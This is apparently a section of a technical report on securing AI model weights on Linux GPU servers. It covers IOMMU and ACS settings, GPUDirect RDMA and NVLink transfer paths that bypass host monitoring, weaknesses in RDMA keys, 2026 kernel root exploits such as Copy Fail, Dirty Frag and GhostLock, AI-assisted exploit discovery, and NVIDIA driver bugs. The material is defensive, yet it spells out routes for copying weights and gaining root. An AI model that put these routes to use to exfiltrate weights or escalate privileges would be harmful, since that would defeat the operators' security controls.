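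At the May summit, Jackman said that a lack of reviewers was holding him back and that he was splitting his patches into smaller pieces, but some of those pieces have little use on their own. In early July he worried about adding a lot of complexity just to speed up memfd_secret, which he said "nobody cares about".

On July 26 he posted a third version, with 26 patches. The new allocator, the mermap and direct-map removal for guest_memfd were still outside the mainline kernel. The series makes memfd_secret the first user of the new allocator, so merging it would reduce the overhead of small pages and TLB flushes. The kernel would still not pin secret memory, so a GPU couldn't fetch weights from it directly.

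## Direct memory access, the IOMMU and GPUDirect RDMA

GPUs, network cards and drives can read memory without going through the CPU, so the page permissions that separate processes don't apply to them. A hardware unit called the IOMMU can limit which addresses each device reaches, but operators of GPU servers often turn it off or bypass it for speed. A network card can also read weights directly from GPU memory and send them to another machine. Protections such as Yama and SELinux can restrict who sets up such a transfer, but they don't monitor the data as it moves.

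### How a device reads memory

NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA* (2026), a guide for driver developers, lists the steps of an ordinary DMA transfer. A program gives a driver an address and a length. The driver calls the kernel to find the physical pages behind that address and pin them, then gives the device the list of pages. The device copies the data itself. The kernel checks the program's right to the memory once, when it pins the pages, and refuses memfd_secret memory at that point. The CPU doesn't check the device's later reads.

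This procedure does not confine the device to the pages on the list. If a driver bug or malicious firmware gives the device another physical address, the device can read the page cache, a checkpoint buffer or the disk encryption key.

The IOMMU can prevent this. It sits between PCIe devices and main memory, according to *IOTLB-SC* (2022), a paper on information leaks through IOMMU caches. When a device sends a request, the IOMMU looks up the address in tables that the kernel maintains for that device or its group. If the kernel has mapped the address, the IOMMU translates it to a physical address. Otherwise it refuses the request. A network card can then reach its own buffers but not the page cache.

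The IOMMU controls access in whole pages, so a device can read unrelated data that shares a page with its buffer. A malicious device may also be able to access memory during startup, before the firmware turns on the IOMMU. Address translation services (ATS) let a device look up translations in advance and mark its requests as already translated, and the IOMMU lets those requests through. ATS is therefore safe only if the device's firmware can be trusted.

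### Four IOMMU settings

The table follows the definitions in */linux/drivers/iommu/Kconfig*, a configuration file in the Linux source code.

| Setting | What a device can reach in CPU memory | Where it is the default |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Everything | Often on Intel servers |
| Passthrough | Everything | Only where an operator or vendor has chosen it |
| Translated, delayed invalidation ("lazy") | Pages mapped for the device and, for a short time, pages recently unmapped | x86 kernels with the IOMMU on, including most AMD servers |
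| Translated, strict | Only pages currently mapped for the device | Most other processors, including Arm |

Lazy mode is faster than strict mode because the kernel clears old entries from the IOMMU's translation cache in batches. In strict mode, it clears the old entry each time it unmaps a page.

The IOMMU is usually on in AMD servers and often off in Intel servers, which has led to complaints about speed. In March 2026, Li cited this difference in *iommu/amd*, a patch to make passthrough the default for AMD. Robin Murphy, who works on Linux's IOMMU code, rejected the proposal. He argued that lazy mode still provides nearly all of the IOMMU's protection, and that strict mode adds protection only for memory that was recently a legitimate buffer for the same device. He said the patch's title should have stated that it silently made AMD systems less secure.

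Murphy's point also applies to weights. In lazy mode, the pages a GPU can still reach after loading are mostly the ones it received the weights through. The larger risk is that the kernel quickly reuses one of those pages for something else, such as a key. Moving from passthrough to lazy mode therefore protects much more than moving from lazy to strict.

GPU vendors often advise the opposite. NVIDIA says that operators must turn the IOMMU off or set it to passthrough for GPUDirect RDMA, because physical addresses must be the same for every device. *Set Up GPUDirect RDMA*, a guide from the US physics laboratory SLAC, tells users to boot with the IOMMU off. Li noted that many manuals recommend passthrough on AMD servers.

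NVIDIA's rule isn't absolute, however. Since CUDA 8, its driver has included functions that map GPU memory into another device's address space, and its advice for virtual machines relies on a working IOMMU. An operator should test translated mode on its own hardware before giving up the IOMMU's protection.

The slowdown from the IOMMU depends heavily on page size. *User Space Network Drivers* (2019) measured a 62% performance loss with small packets and 4 KB pages, but no loss with 2 MB pages, because the IOMMU's cache then covers far more memory. Weights move in large transfers, so the IOMMU should slow them much less than it slows small packets.

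If the operator needs full speed, passthrough is better than turning the IOMMU off. It lets ordinary drivers bypass translation but keeps translation available for isolating devices that programs control directly, according to the commit message that introduced the setting (*Allow default domain type to be set on the kernel command line*, gem5's copy). Turning on translation is not a complete defense against a compromised GPU. Two of the GPU Rowhammer attacks published in 2026 need the IOMMU off, according to *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026), but *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that gained root with it on.

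### GPUDirect RDMA step by step

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets a network card read or write another machine's memory without involving that machine's CPU. GPUDirect RDMA extends this to GPU memory. Training and serving clusters use it because copying data through CPU memory is slower.

GPUDirect RDMA relies on a feature of PCIe, the bus that connects devices to the CPU. Each device can expose some or all of its memory through windows called base address registers (BARs), which other devices can read and write as if they were ordinary memory. The window was as small as 256 MB on old NVIDIA GPUs, but current data-center models can usually expose all of their memory.

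A remote read of GPU memory takes six steps:

1. **Registration.** A program asks the network card's driver to register a region of GPU memory.
2. **Pinning.** NVIDIA's driver fixes the region in place and makes it reachable through the PCIe window.
3. **Key creation.** The network card stores the region's addresses and permissions, and issues a number called a remote key.
4. **Key exchange.** The program sends the region's address and key to the remote machine, usually over an existing connection.
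5. **Request.** The remote machine's network card sends a read request containing the address and key.
6. **Transfer.** The local card checks the request, reads the GPU's memory over PCIe and sends the data.

Two mechanisms can connect the drivers in step 2. The older is nvidia-peermem, a kernel module that connects the GPU driver to Linux's RDMA code. Administrators have to load it after every boot, according to NVIDIA's *GPU troubleshooting*. The newer is dma-buf, a standard Linux interface that lets one driver share a buffer with another as a file descriptor. It works with NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver and makes nvidia-peermem unnecessary.

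As with CUDA's memory handles, an attacker could copy a dma-buf descriptor with pidfd_getfd unless Yama is at level 3. With either mechanism, NVIDIA's driver normally lets only the process that owns GPU memory register it, so root can't simply register the serving process's memory from another program. The exception is an older token system, which NVIDIA has deprecated but still supports. Anyone with a process's two tokens can map its GPU memory, though one token is a random 64-bit number.

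### Weights that never enter CPU memory

Once a program has finished the first four steps, the transfer doesn't involve the CPU. The reading process doesn't attach to another process, so Yama's restrictions don't apply. SELinux can control which processes open the network card's device files, but it can't check individual reads. An eBPF monitor can record the registration but not the transfers that follow. Host firewalls can't filter the packets because RDMA bypasses the kernel's network code, so the network card or the switches have to limit outgoing traffic.

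This route is also fast. At 400 gigabits per second, one network card can send a GPU's 125 GB share of a 1 TB model in 2.5 seconds. A host with eight GPUs and a card for each can send the whole model in the same time. Clusters normally keep their RDMA network separate from the internet, so a thief would still need a way to get the model from the receiving machine out of the cluster.

Reinforcement-learning systems already move whole models like this when they pass updated weights from training to serving GPUs. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes software from the AI search company Perplexity that updates a trillion-parameter model in 1.3 seconds. Each training GPU writes directly into the memory of the serving GPUs, without involving the serving nodes' CPUs.

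The permissions needed depend on the direction of the transfer. If the training host writes the weights to the serving host, the training host's memory needs no remote permissions, and the serving host only has to allow remote writes. The operator can then register weight memory without remote read permission, so a stolen key can't be used to read it remotely. But code inside the training process can still write the weights to any machine that will accept them.

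Some systems do put copies of the weights in CPU memory. *Miles v0.1* (2026) sends every outgoing write through a shared pinned buffer there. It cut the time to update a 744-billion-parameter model from 58.30 to 8.48 seconds, so staging through CPU memory isn't necessarily slow. But the buffer is in the direct map, which exposes the weights to every CPU-side route described in earlier sections.

Some recent racks link many hosts with NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, which also lets GPUs copy weights between hosts without a network card. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses NVLink to start new copies of a model. One host creates a 64-byte handle for each GPU's weights. Another host uses the handle to map that memory in about 10 milliseconds, then copies the weights at 700 GB per second or more. For a 1.6-trillion-parameter model split over four GPUs, each GPU's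 217 GB takes about 0.3 seconds. The handle works only within a group of hosts that NVIDIA's software allows to share memory, so the operator should keep that group as small as the workload permits.

### Traffic that bypasses the IOMMU

Many GPU servers connect GPUs and network cards to the same PCIe switch, a chip on the motherboard, not a network switch. The IOMMU is farther up, where PCIe meets the CPU. If the switch forwards a request straight from the network card to the GPU, the request never reaches the IOMMU, even if the IOMMU is in strict mode.

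PCIe access control services (ACS) can prevent that. These settings on each switch port can force requests between devices to go up to the CPU, where the IOMMU checks them before they go back down. Other ACS settings check that a device isn't sending requests under another device's identity.

On servers without virtual machines, NVIDIA tells operators to turn ACS off. It warns that sending all traffic through the CPU can cause "a significant performance reduction or even a hang", but gives no measurement. AMD's *Troubleshooting for common GPU cluster networking issues* gives the same advice. Suppose two GPUs and two 400-gigabit network cards share a switch that has one 16-lane PCIe 5.0 link to the CPU. Together the cards need 100 GB per second, but the link carries about 63 GB per second in each direction. Redirected traffic would reach at most about 63% of full speed, before any delay from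 the IOMMU.

Virtual machines need ACS because without it a device assigned to one machine might reach a device assigned to another. Both vendors recommend also enabling ATS to recover the speed lost to ACS. Using the two together still protects against a customer who misuses a device from inside a virtual machine, but not against malicious firmware in the device.

NVIDIA's advice for its newer hardware is more selective. For Grace Blackwell systems with ConnectX-8 network cards, NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Testing* specifies which ACS settings to turn on or off at each port, and tells operators to remove an old software package that forces ACS off. As those settings are defined, the network card can still read GPU memory directly, but requests that the GPU starts have to go through the CPU. The IOMMU can therefore check some traffic without slowing the transfers that need the most speed. Operators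 who reuse an old script that disables all ACS settings would lose this protection.

### Weaknesses of RDMA keys

A remote key works for anyone who can present it over an accepted connection. According to *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025), someone with a valid key and the matching address can read or write the memory without further authentication. The design came from supercomputers, where every machine trusted the others.

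Tsai and Zhang (2019), in *A Double-Edged Sword*, registered thousands of memory regions on three generations of Mellanox (now NVIDIA) cards, ConnectX-3 to ConnectX-5, and found that the regions' keys followed a predictable sequence. An attacker would also have to guess the memory address, and the paper doesn't demonstrate a complete attack. Current AI servers use later cards, so operators should test whether theirs still generate predictable keys.

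The card also checks which connection a request belongs to. According to *NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022), the card first looks for an open connection that matches the sender's network address and the connection number. It then compares the packet's sequence number with its own count, and finally checks whether that connection may use the key. But the tested cards assigned connection numbers in order, starting from the same value after each reboot.

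Taranov and colleagues showed that an unprivileged user could impersonate another program's connection on the same network card and inject packets into it. The attack worked even on the kernel's connections, and the researchers used it to gain unauthorized access to remote storage. The attacker needed an account on the host and access to the same physical card, with no virtualization separating the two users. Encrypting the network traffic with IPsec didn't prevent the attack, because the card encrypted the attacker's packets too. IPsec would stop an attacker with root on a different machine from forging packets.

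If a host keeps its encrypted weight files on remote storage, the first kind of access would yield only ciphertext, but access to registered GPU memory would be worse. Containers that don't need RDMA shouldn't be able to open the card's device files, and those that do should each get a separate virtual card.

*ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov et al., 2021) also found existing RDMA protections insufficient against attackers on the hosts and inside the network. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) points out that the common Ethernet version of RDMA has no encryption of its own. Attacks are also hard to detect because, as Xing and Hsu note, RDMA systems can't produce audit trails for later investigation.

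These weaknesses make it easier for an attacker to move from one host to others. The processes in a training job routinely exchange memory keys, so an attacker who takes over one process gets keys to memory on other hosts. If those hosts allow remote reads of their weight buffers, the attacker can read the weights without breaking into the hosts.

Shorter-lived keys would reduce the damage, but registering memory is slow, so software avoids repeating it. NVIDIA recommends keeping GPU memory pinned after a transfer in case the program needs it again. *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training at Scale* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance system that registers memory in large blocks (4 MB, for example) and reuses them. On one serving host, about 2.2 GB stayed registered. Keeping blocks registered is safe only if they hold nothing secret between transfers, so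 a better compromise is to register small buffers for data that has to move and leave weights unregistered whenever possible.

### Devices that operators have to trust

Each device with DMA runs firmware that the host's kernel can't inspect. The table lists those that matter most on a GPU node.

| Device | What malicious firmware could reach |
|---|---|
| GPU | All of its own memory, plus the CPU memory mapped for it |
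| Network card with its own processor | GPU memory registered with it, CPU memory mapped for it, and any unencrypted traffic it carries |
| Management controller | The boot process and, on some motherboards, CPU memory by DMA |
| Storage device | CPU memory mapped for it, and GPU memory if the host loads files straight to the GPU |
| NVLink switch | Data moving between GPUs, unless the GPUs encrypt it |

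With the IOMMU off or in passthrough, the first four could reach all CPU memory. Without ACS, devices behind the same PCIe switch as a GPU may also reach that GPU's memory window. NVLink traffic doesn't go through the IOMMU in any mode.

The GPU has its own management processor, which Lin and colleagues describe as running trusted firmware that sets up the GPU and manages its resources. If the kernel encrypts the disk, a storage device normally handles only ciphertext, but its firmware could use DMA to read the plaintext elsewhere in memory.

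Network cards with their own processors can improve security or weaken it. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* proposes using NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a card that runs its own operating system, to issue short-lived keys and isolate customers from one another. Root access on the host may then not be enough to change the access rules. But anyone who takes over the card controls both the rules and the traffic, so the card needs the same careful administration as the host.

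The risk is greater on rented hardware. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) lists three places outside the customer's own software from which someone could reach the weights: another host or virtual machine, another GPU on the same NVLink network, and the physical hardware. It cites earlier work in which a host with modified drivers copied GPU memory through spare PCIe capacity without interrupting the model. The paper's defense scatters the weights in GPU memory so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. It doesn't protect against someone who controls the serving host's operating system, because the layout is available there.

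Device makers reduce the risk by having hardware accept only signed firmware. For example, NVIDIA's sample output for ConnectX-8 cards shows secure boot enabled. As with signed kernel modules, older firmware with a valid signature may still contain a known flaw. Attesting only the host's boot software leaves out most of these devices, so a key server should also check their firmware versions where the hardware can report them.

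### What root can change on a running host

If the IOMMU is off or in passthrough mode, an attacker with root can use a PCI device to read all CPU memory, unless kernel lockdown bans direct access to PCI devices. The same ban prevents root from turning off ACS with setpci, the tool in NVIDIA's instructions, so a locked-down host needs its ACS settings in firmware or on the kernel command line.

Linux also has an official interface, VFIO, for giving a user program control of a device. Virtual machines and some fast network programs use it. VFIO detaches the device from its normal driver, and the IOMMU restricts the device to memory that the program has mapped for it. Root can therefore hand a network card to its own program but can't use the card to read the serving process's CPU memory.

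VFIO is riskier in three situations:

- **No IOMMU.** Some kernels include an unsafe mode that lets VFIO work without one. A program can then make the device read any CPU memory. Operators should build their kernels without this mode.
- **ACS turned off after boot.** Linux normally puts devices that can reach each other directly into one group, and VFIO won't hand over one of them while the others still use ordinary drivers. But Linux forms the groups when it detects the devices. If an administrator disables ACS later, a network card in root's hands could probably read the memory window of a GPU that is still serving a model.
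- **A GPU that still holds data.** Root can stop the serving process and take over its GPU. If the reset between owners doesn't clear the memory, the weights may still be there.

Lockdown's list of restricted interfaces does not include VFIO, so operators should assume that all three remain possible in confidentiality mode. Lockdown also does not stop root from changing the IOMMU mode, which, according to the Linux configuration file, is possible on a running host for some devices. Switching to passthrough generally requires detaching the device from its driver first, which would interrupt the device's work.

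Using VFIO's unsafe mode and changing the IOMMU mode both require CAP_SYS_RAWIO, the capability for direct hardware access. The SELinux policy described earlier denies this capability to every process, so it blocks both operations, which lockdown does not. The policy should also deny administrators access to VFIO's device files.

Tsai and Zhang report that ConnectX-4 and later network cards let programs register memory by its physical address, which saves translation time. This feature is worth checking for, because if a driver still offers it and the IOMMU doesn't restrict the card, root might be able to register memory that belongs to other processes. With the IOMMU in translated mode, the card could reach only pages that the kernel had mapped for it.

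## Kernel vulnerabilities as the limit on software protection

The kernel enforces Yama, kernel lockdown, SELinux and process isolation on other software, so an attacker who controls the kernel can disable them all. Between April and November 2026, researchers published a long series of serious Linux flaws, many of which AI tools helped find. Some gave attackers root, others gave them control of the kernel, and a few let them break in over the network without an account.

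### What control of the kernel adds to root

Yama, lockdown and SELinux store their settings in kernel memory, which also holds every process's user ID, capabilities and security label. An attacker who can write to kernel memory can change any of them. On a host that runs Linux directly on the hardware, no other software checks those values.

The page tables matter even more for protecting weights. An attacker who can edit them can map the serving process's pages, including secret memory, into their own process. They could also change the IOMMU's tables to let a network card read any CPU memory.

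Many widely reported root exploits don't let attackers run code in the kernel. CVE-2026-46333, a flaw in the ptrace permission check, let attackers become root without doing so. SELinux can contain such a root process if the policy restricts its label, and lockdown and Yama still apply. GhostLock, a flaw in the code that programs use to wait for one another, is more serious. Whittaker (2026), in *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011*, reports that attackers can use it to run code with kernel privileges, so none of those restrictions would hold.

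### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

On April 29, the security company Theori published Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a flaw that let any local user alter the kernel's cached copy of any file they could read. An attacker would usually gain root by altering a setuid program, which runs as root no matter who starts it. *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) traces the flaw to a 2017 optimization in the kernel's cryptography code. A single 732-byte script worked on Ubuntu 24.04, Amazon Linux 2023, Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL) 10.1 and SUSE 16, and it didn't need the precise timing that many kernel exploits do.

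The first affected version is 4.14 according to the kernel project's record, posted on the security mailing list of Openwall (2026), but 4.17 according to *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), a note from CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates vulnerability reports. All containers on a host share one page cache, so an attacker in one container could also change files that other containers or the host were using.

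Dirty Frag followed on May 7. It combined two flaws in the kernel's network code, with much the same effect. According to InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag*, the first dates from January 2017 and requires permission to create a namespace, which Ubuntu sometimes blocks. The second dates from June 2023 and requires a module that most distributions leave out but Ubuntu loads by default. Together they gave root on every major distribution that their discoverer, Hyunwoo Kim, tested. Kim had planned to publish on May 12, but someone else released one of the flaws early (Rice 2026, *Copy Fail and Its Descendants*).

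Fixing this type of flaw proved difficult. Rice reports that the Dirty Frag patch made an older flaw exploitable, which another researcher published as Fragnesia on May 13. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* that a root exploit appeared in October for ZDI-CAN-33367, a flaw in code that the Dirty Frag fix had missed.

### The flaws that followed

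UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* has nine entries up to early July. All nine have public exploit code and a patch, and the university lists two, Copy Fail and Bad Epoll, as actively exploited. The next table covers some of the most important flaws after May.

| Flaw | Public by | Affected kernels | Access required | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Epoll | July 3 | 6.4 and later | Local account | Public |
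| GhostLock | July 7 | 2.6.39 (2011) and later | Local account | Detailed write-up |
| ZDI-CAN-33367 | October 21 | Kernels of AlmaLinux, CloudLinux, Debian and Ubuntu, among others | Local account | Public before a merged fix |
| OVSwrap | October 27 | About 13 years of releases | Local account | Public |
| CVE-2026-98432 | October 27 | Kernels of Ubuntu, RHEL and others | Network access to a program that accepts multipath TCP | Anthropic's model wrote one |
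| NFS2ROOT | November 20 | 3.16 (2014) and later | Network access to the host's NFS file server | An AI system wrote one, not public |

The local flaws can be exploited under few preconditions. Nebula Security's *IonStack part II* (2026) reports that GhostLock requires no special privilege or kernel setting, works 97% of the time and lets an attacker escape from a container. SC Media's *‘Bad Epoll’ vulnerability allows root access on Linux and Android* (2026) reports that the Bad Epoll exploit works even from inside Chrome's sandbox. According to Gayathri G's *CVE-2026-64531* (2026), an attacker can use OVSwrap, a flaw in the Open vSwitch networking module, even on a host with no virtual switch set up. Antipov's *Четыре старые ошибки Linux получили рабочие эксплойты для root* (2026) describes working root exploits for four more old flaws, one up to 21 years old.

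The two network flaws matter more for a well-isolated host, because the attacker doesn't have to get a program running there first. GPU nodes are usually clients of NFS, a system for sharing files over a network, but the storage machines that hold checkpoints may well be NFS servers. OpenSec's *NFS2ROOT (CVE-2026-99362)* (2026) advises closing port 2049 in the firewall until the operator can install the new kernel.

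Multipath TCP, which lets one connection use several network paths, is harder to find on a host. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) notes that programs written in Go have accepted it by default since Go 1.24. Much of the software that manages containers is written in Go, so a GPU node could be exposed even if no one chose to use multipath TCP.

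### Testing the other defenses against Copy Fail

dm-verity would not notice Copy Fail. According to the Linux kernel documentation, it checks a block only when the kernel first reads it into the page cache, and Copy Fail changes the cached copy afterward. The kernel also doesn't register the change, so it never writes the altered page to disk. If it later drops the page and reads the block again, the original content returns and passes the check. Attestation would miss the change too, since it covers only the boot.

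CERT/CC warns that the change can bypass file-integrity checks for the same reason. But a tool that reads the file normally gets the altered copy, so it might catch the attack if it runs while that copy is still in memory.

Seccomp helps only partly. The exploit needs an AF_ALG socket, which gives programs access to the kernel's cryptography. Docker (2026) first changed its default seccomp filter to block these sockets, but programs can also create them through an older system call whose arguments seccomp can't inspect. Docker then blocked that call entirely, but had to allow it again because the block broke networking for many 32-bit programs.

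Docker's second attempt used AppArmor and SELinux, which check the request when the kernel creates the socket, whichever system call the program used. Both can block AF_ALG completely, but only if the policy covers the process. RHEL normally has SELinux on, but the exploit still worked there from an ordinary account. The three-label policy described earlier would have stopped it, because none of its rules allow AF_ALG sockets.

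If the distribution built the affected code as a module, removing that module also works. If the code is compiled into the kernel, the operator has to disable it with a boot setting and restart. Either step protects against Copy Fail but not Dirty Frag, which uses other modules.

Lockdown and Yama don't block Copy Fail, because the exploit neither loads a module nor attaches to a process. They still limit what an attacker can do after becoming root, but the attacker may not need root to reach the weights. An attacker who can read the model server's code could alter it in memory, and the server might run the altered code under its own account and label. A policy that denies write access to those files doesn't help, because the flaw turns read access into write access. Only the server should be able to read its code, and its container shouldn't share image layers with untrusted containers.

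A minimal operating system such as Talos gives only partial protection. Sidero Labs' *Exploit Fail* argues that Copy Fail "barely scratches" Talos, because the host has no Python, no interactive users and no setuid programs. But the official advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *GHSA-m38g-vww2-mvgx* (2026), says that anyone who could start an ordinary container on a worker node could gain root on the host by altering a program in a privileged container. Sidero Labs concedes this risk and lists among the exposed containers device plugins, which GPU nodes typically run to assign GPUs to workloads.

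### How long hosts stayed exposed

| Date in 2026 | Copy Fail event | Days since the public fix |
|---|---|---|
| March 23 | Theori reports the flaw to kernel developers | – |
| April 1 | The fix enters the mainline kernel | 0 |
| April 29 | Theori publishes the flaw and an exploit | 28 |
| May 5 | Amazon Linux 2023 releases a fixed kernel | 34 |
| June 18 | An Ubuntu kernel for AWS gets the fix | 78 |

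The last two dates come from Amazon Linux's *ALAS2023-2026-1651* (2026) and Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026061862* (2026). Kernel developers took nine days to fix the flaw, so most of the delay came afterward. Security analyst Will Dormann (wdormann) says Theori appears to have told the kernel developers but not the distributions. The kernel project gives a CVE number to almost any bug that might be exploitable, so this one was easy to overlook. In *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01*, Sultan (2026) counted 481 in less than a month. He judged that none generally needed an emergency patch, though a few were urgent for particular setups.

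Talos users could install a fixed version before Theori published anything, because Talos regularly adopts new stable kernels, whether or not they are labeled as security updates.

Vendors can be slow to release fixes even after a clear warning. According to The Hacker News, Ubuntu and RHEL still had no fixed kernel for CVE-2026-98432 on October 29, although developers had already fixed every maintained stable branch. Training clusters may wait even longer. In a bulletin on Copy Fail and related flaws, AWS promised to automatically patch existing machines in SageMaker, its machine-learning service, except those in HyperPod, its product for large training clusters.

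### What lowers the risk

Hosts can reduce their exposure to kernel vulnerabilities by including fewer modules. Seven of the nine entries in UW–Madison's tracker concern optional components, such as RxRPC, a protocol mainly for one distributed file system. A GPU host that doesn't run virtual machines could leave out most of them. Amazon Linux was unaffected by Fragnesia because it doesn't supply the module that the exploit used, according to AWS's *"Fragnesia" Local Privilege Escalation report* (2026). AWS's *"Dirty Frag" and other issues in Amazon Linux kernels* recommends setting modules_disabled to protect against Dirty Frag. Kernel developers are also reducing the attack surface. Discussions on Openwall report that the maintainer of AF_ALG has accepted a patch marking it as deprecated. But every host needs TCP and the core functions involved in GhostLock and Bad Epoll.

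A live patch replaces a faulty function in the running kernel, so a training job doesn't have to stop. SUSE told CERT/CC that it had released live patches for Copy Fail. Linux loads live patches as modules, so an operator who has set modules_disabled can't use them. A live patch also doesn't remove an attacker who has already broken in.

**Sandboxed kernels.** gVisor handles most of a container's system calls itself, so they rarely reach the host's kernel. A microVM runner such as Firecracker gives each workload its own kernel. InfoQ quotes the security researcher Casey Ellis recommending both for untrusted code. CERT/CC confirms that virtual machines confine Copy Fail attacks, and gVisor should too, because the attack's request for an AF_ALG socket never reaches the host's kernel. Neither is a complete barrier. Januscape, published in July, escapes KVM virtual machines, and Sultan lists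 another escape from confidential virtual machines on AMD processors. A sandbox that uses a GPU also has to pass requests to the host's GPU driver, which brings back part of the risk.

**Dedicated hosts.** Xint Code's *Copy Fail* rates the flaw as a high risk on machines that several users or customers share, or that run code from outside, and a medium risk on a server with one owner. The difference is probably larger for a host that runs only a model server. An attacker who takes over that server can already read its weights, so a local kernel flaw adds little. The flaw is far more useful on a host that also runs code written by users or AI agents, because it lets an attacker move from a container without weights to the process that has them. Running model servers on separate hosts is therefore the best protection against the local flaws, but it doesn't protect against NFS2ROOT or CVE-2026-98432.

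**Fast node replacement.** Changes made through Copy Fail disappear when a node restarts, and a fresh image brings a fixed kernel. If a node takes 30 minutes to rebuild and an operator replaces 5% of a serving fleet at a time, replacing the whole fleet takes 10 hours. A training run may have to pause. At $3 per GPU-hour, stopping 100,000 GPUs for 20 minutes costs about $100,000, so ten emergency restarts a year would cost about $1 million. That is a small expense for a laboratory that trains at this scale, and avoiding it hardly justifies leaving a public root exploit unpatched for weeks.

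### AI-assisted discovery and the time left for patching

Theori's AI tool, Xint Code, found Copy Fail in about an hour of scanning, but Im explains that the researcher Taeyang Lee already suspected this kind of flaw and that the prompt told the tool what to look for. Other searches needed less guidance. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic ran Claude Code, the company's coding agent, over every source file in the kernel and had found five flaws by April. According to InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026), one of them had been in the kernel since 2003.

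AI systems now write exploits as well. Anthropic's model wrote one for CVE-2026-98432 that runs commands as root on a remote server. OpenSec's system found the NFS flaw and built a working exploit without human involvement. A French government researcher had sent kernel developers a fix for that flaw on August 17, five weeks before OpenSec's system flagged it, but the CVE record did not appear until November 20. An attacker with a similar tool would have had about three months to exploit the flaw before the record appeared.

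Rice says the time between a fix appearing in the kernel's public code and a working exploit has fallen from weeks to hours. He doesn't give measurements, but the quick exploit for CVE-2026-46333 is consistent with his claim. Since a public fix now effectively reveals the flaw, exposure begins when the fix is published. On that basis, Amazon Linux 2023 users were exposed to Copy Fail for 34 days, although the update came six days after Theori's announcement.

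The number of published exploits overstates the danger. Rice found more than 300 public repositories for Copy Fail, but over 85% of the exploits his company reviewed were copies or cosmetic changes. An attacker still needs only one reliable exploit, and the copies mostly waste defenders' time.

Defenders benefit from the same tools. Kernel maintainers told Carlini that they were getting five to ten valid AI-assisted reports a day, and attackers can no longer use the flaws they fix on updated hosts. Red Hat points out that someone still has to confirm, rank and fix the flaws after they are found. Some vendors do this quickly. AlmaLinux had test kernels for Dirty Frag on the day it became public and released the final ones the next day.

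A laboratory can also scan the kernel code it runs for flaws. If it has removed unneeded modules, this is much less code than the whole of Linux. A clean scan doesn't prove the code is safe. Anthropic's Mythos model found one flaw in the epoll code but missed another nearby, Bad Epoll, which a researcher later found by hand.

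## The GPU driver and attacks through GPU memory

Operators can remove many kernel modules from a GPU node, but not NVIDIA's driver. It runs with full kernel privileges and takes requests from every process that uses a GPU, so a flaw in it can give an unprivileged attacker control of the host. Researchers have also gained control of a host by flipping bits in a GPU's memory, but so far only on workstation and consumer cards, not the data-center GPUs that run the largest models.

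### What the driver does and why it has to stay

A program that uses a GPU relies on NVIDIA's libraries, which run with the program's ordinary privileges. Lin and colleagues explain in *GPUBreach* that these libraries depend on the kernel driver for every important operation. The driver allocates GPU memory, submits work, moves data between the CPU and the GPU, and switches the GPU from one process to another.

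The GPU driver also keeps processes apart. Each process has its own set of GPU addresses, and the driver builds the page tables that translate them into physical locations. A process can't read another's weights if its tables have no entry for them. The tables are stored in GPU memory, and each entry can point to either GPU or CPU memory. An attacker who can rewrite the entries can therefore read all of the GPU's memory, plus any CPU memory the IOMMU lets the GPU reach.

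Programs send requests to the driver through ioctl, a system call for device-specific commands. The security company Quarkslab found that unprivileged users can send most of these commands. NVIDIA meant the commands for its own libraries, but any program can use the command definitions in the source code of the open kernel modules, which NVIDIA has distributed since 2022.

A serving node needs the main module because no program can use the GPU without it. It normally also needs nvidia-uvm, which manages memory shared between the CPU and GPU, because CUDA depends on it. A server can leave out the display modules, but that removes only a small part of the code.

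Filtering the requests is also difficult. SELinux can allow or refuse ioctl commands by number, but the main module packs many different operations into a few commands, so restricting access to the GPU device files is still the more practical control.

### Quarkslab's route from an ordinary process to the kernel

In 2025, Quarkslab examined how the open kernel modules manage memory and found two bugs:

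- **CVE-2025-23300.** A process could ask nvidia-uvm to map a type of memory that doesn't belong to any GPU. The driver tried to look up the GPU anyway and followed an empty pointer. Linux calls such an error an oops. By default it kills the process responsible and keeps the rest of the system running.
- **CVE-2025-23280.** During some operations, the main module keeps a temporary record on the kernel stack, the working memory of the current system call, and links it into a structure that the whole driver shares. If an oops interrupts the operation, the kernel frees the stack but the link remains. The driver later follows the link into memory that may have a new owner.

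Quarkslab used the first bug to trigger the second, then put its own data in the freed memory. This let an unprivileged process read and write kernel memory and open a root shell. The test machine was a laptop running Ubuntu 24.04 and driver version 570.86.15.

The exploit would be harder to use on a server. It used the laptop's webcam driver to control the freed memory, so an attacker on a GPU node would need another method. Quarkslab expects the exploit to fail on most machines under constant heavy load. The first bug also leaves most of the NVIDIA driver locked, which would probably stall a model server and alert the operator, but an attacker with kernel access needs only a moment to copy a decryption key.

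Operators can block this route with panic_on_oops, a setting that stops the machine after an oops. But anyone who can cause an oops can then take the host out of service.

An attacker who already has root can also use bugs like these to gain kernel-level access, because lockdown checks the driver's signature when the driver loads but doesn't restrict later requests to it. An SELinux policy can prevent this by denying administrators access to the GPU device files, but it can't deny the model server access because the server has to use the GPU.

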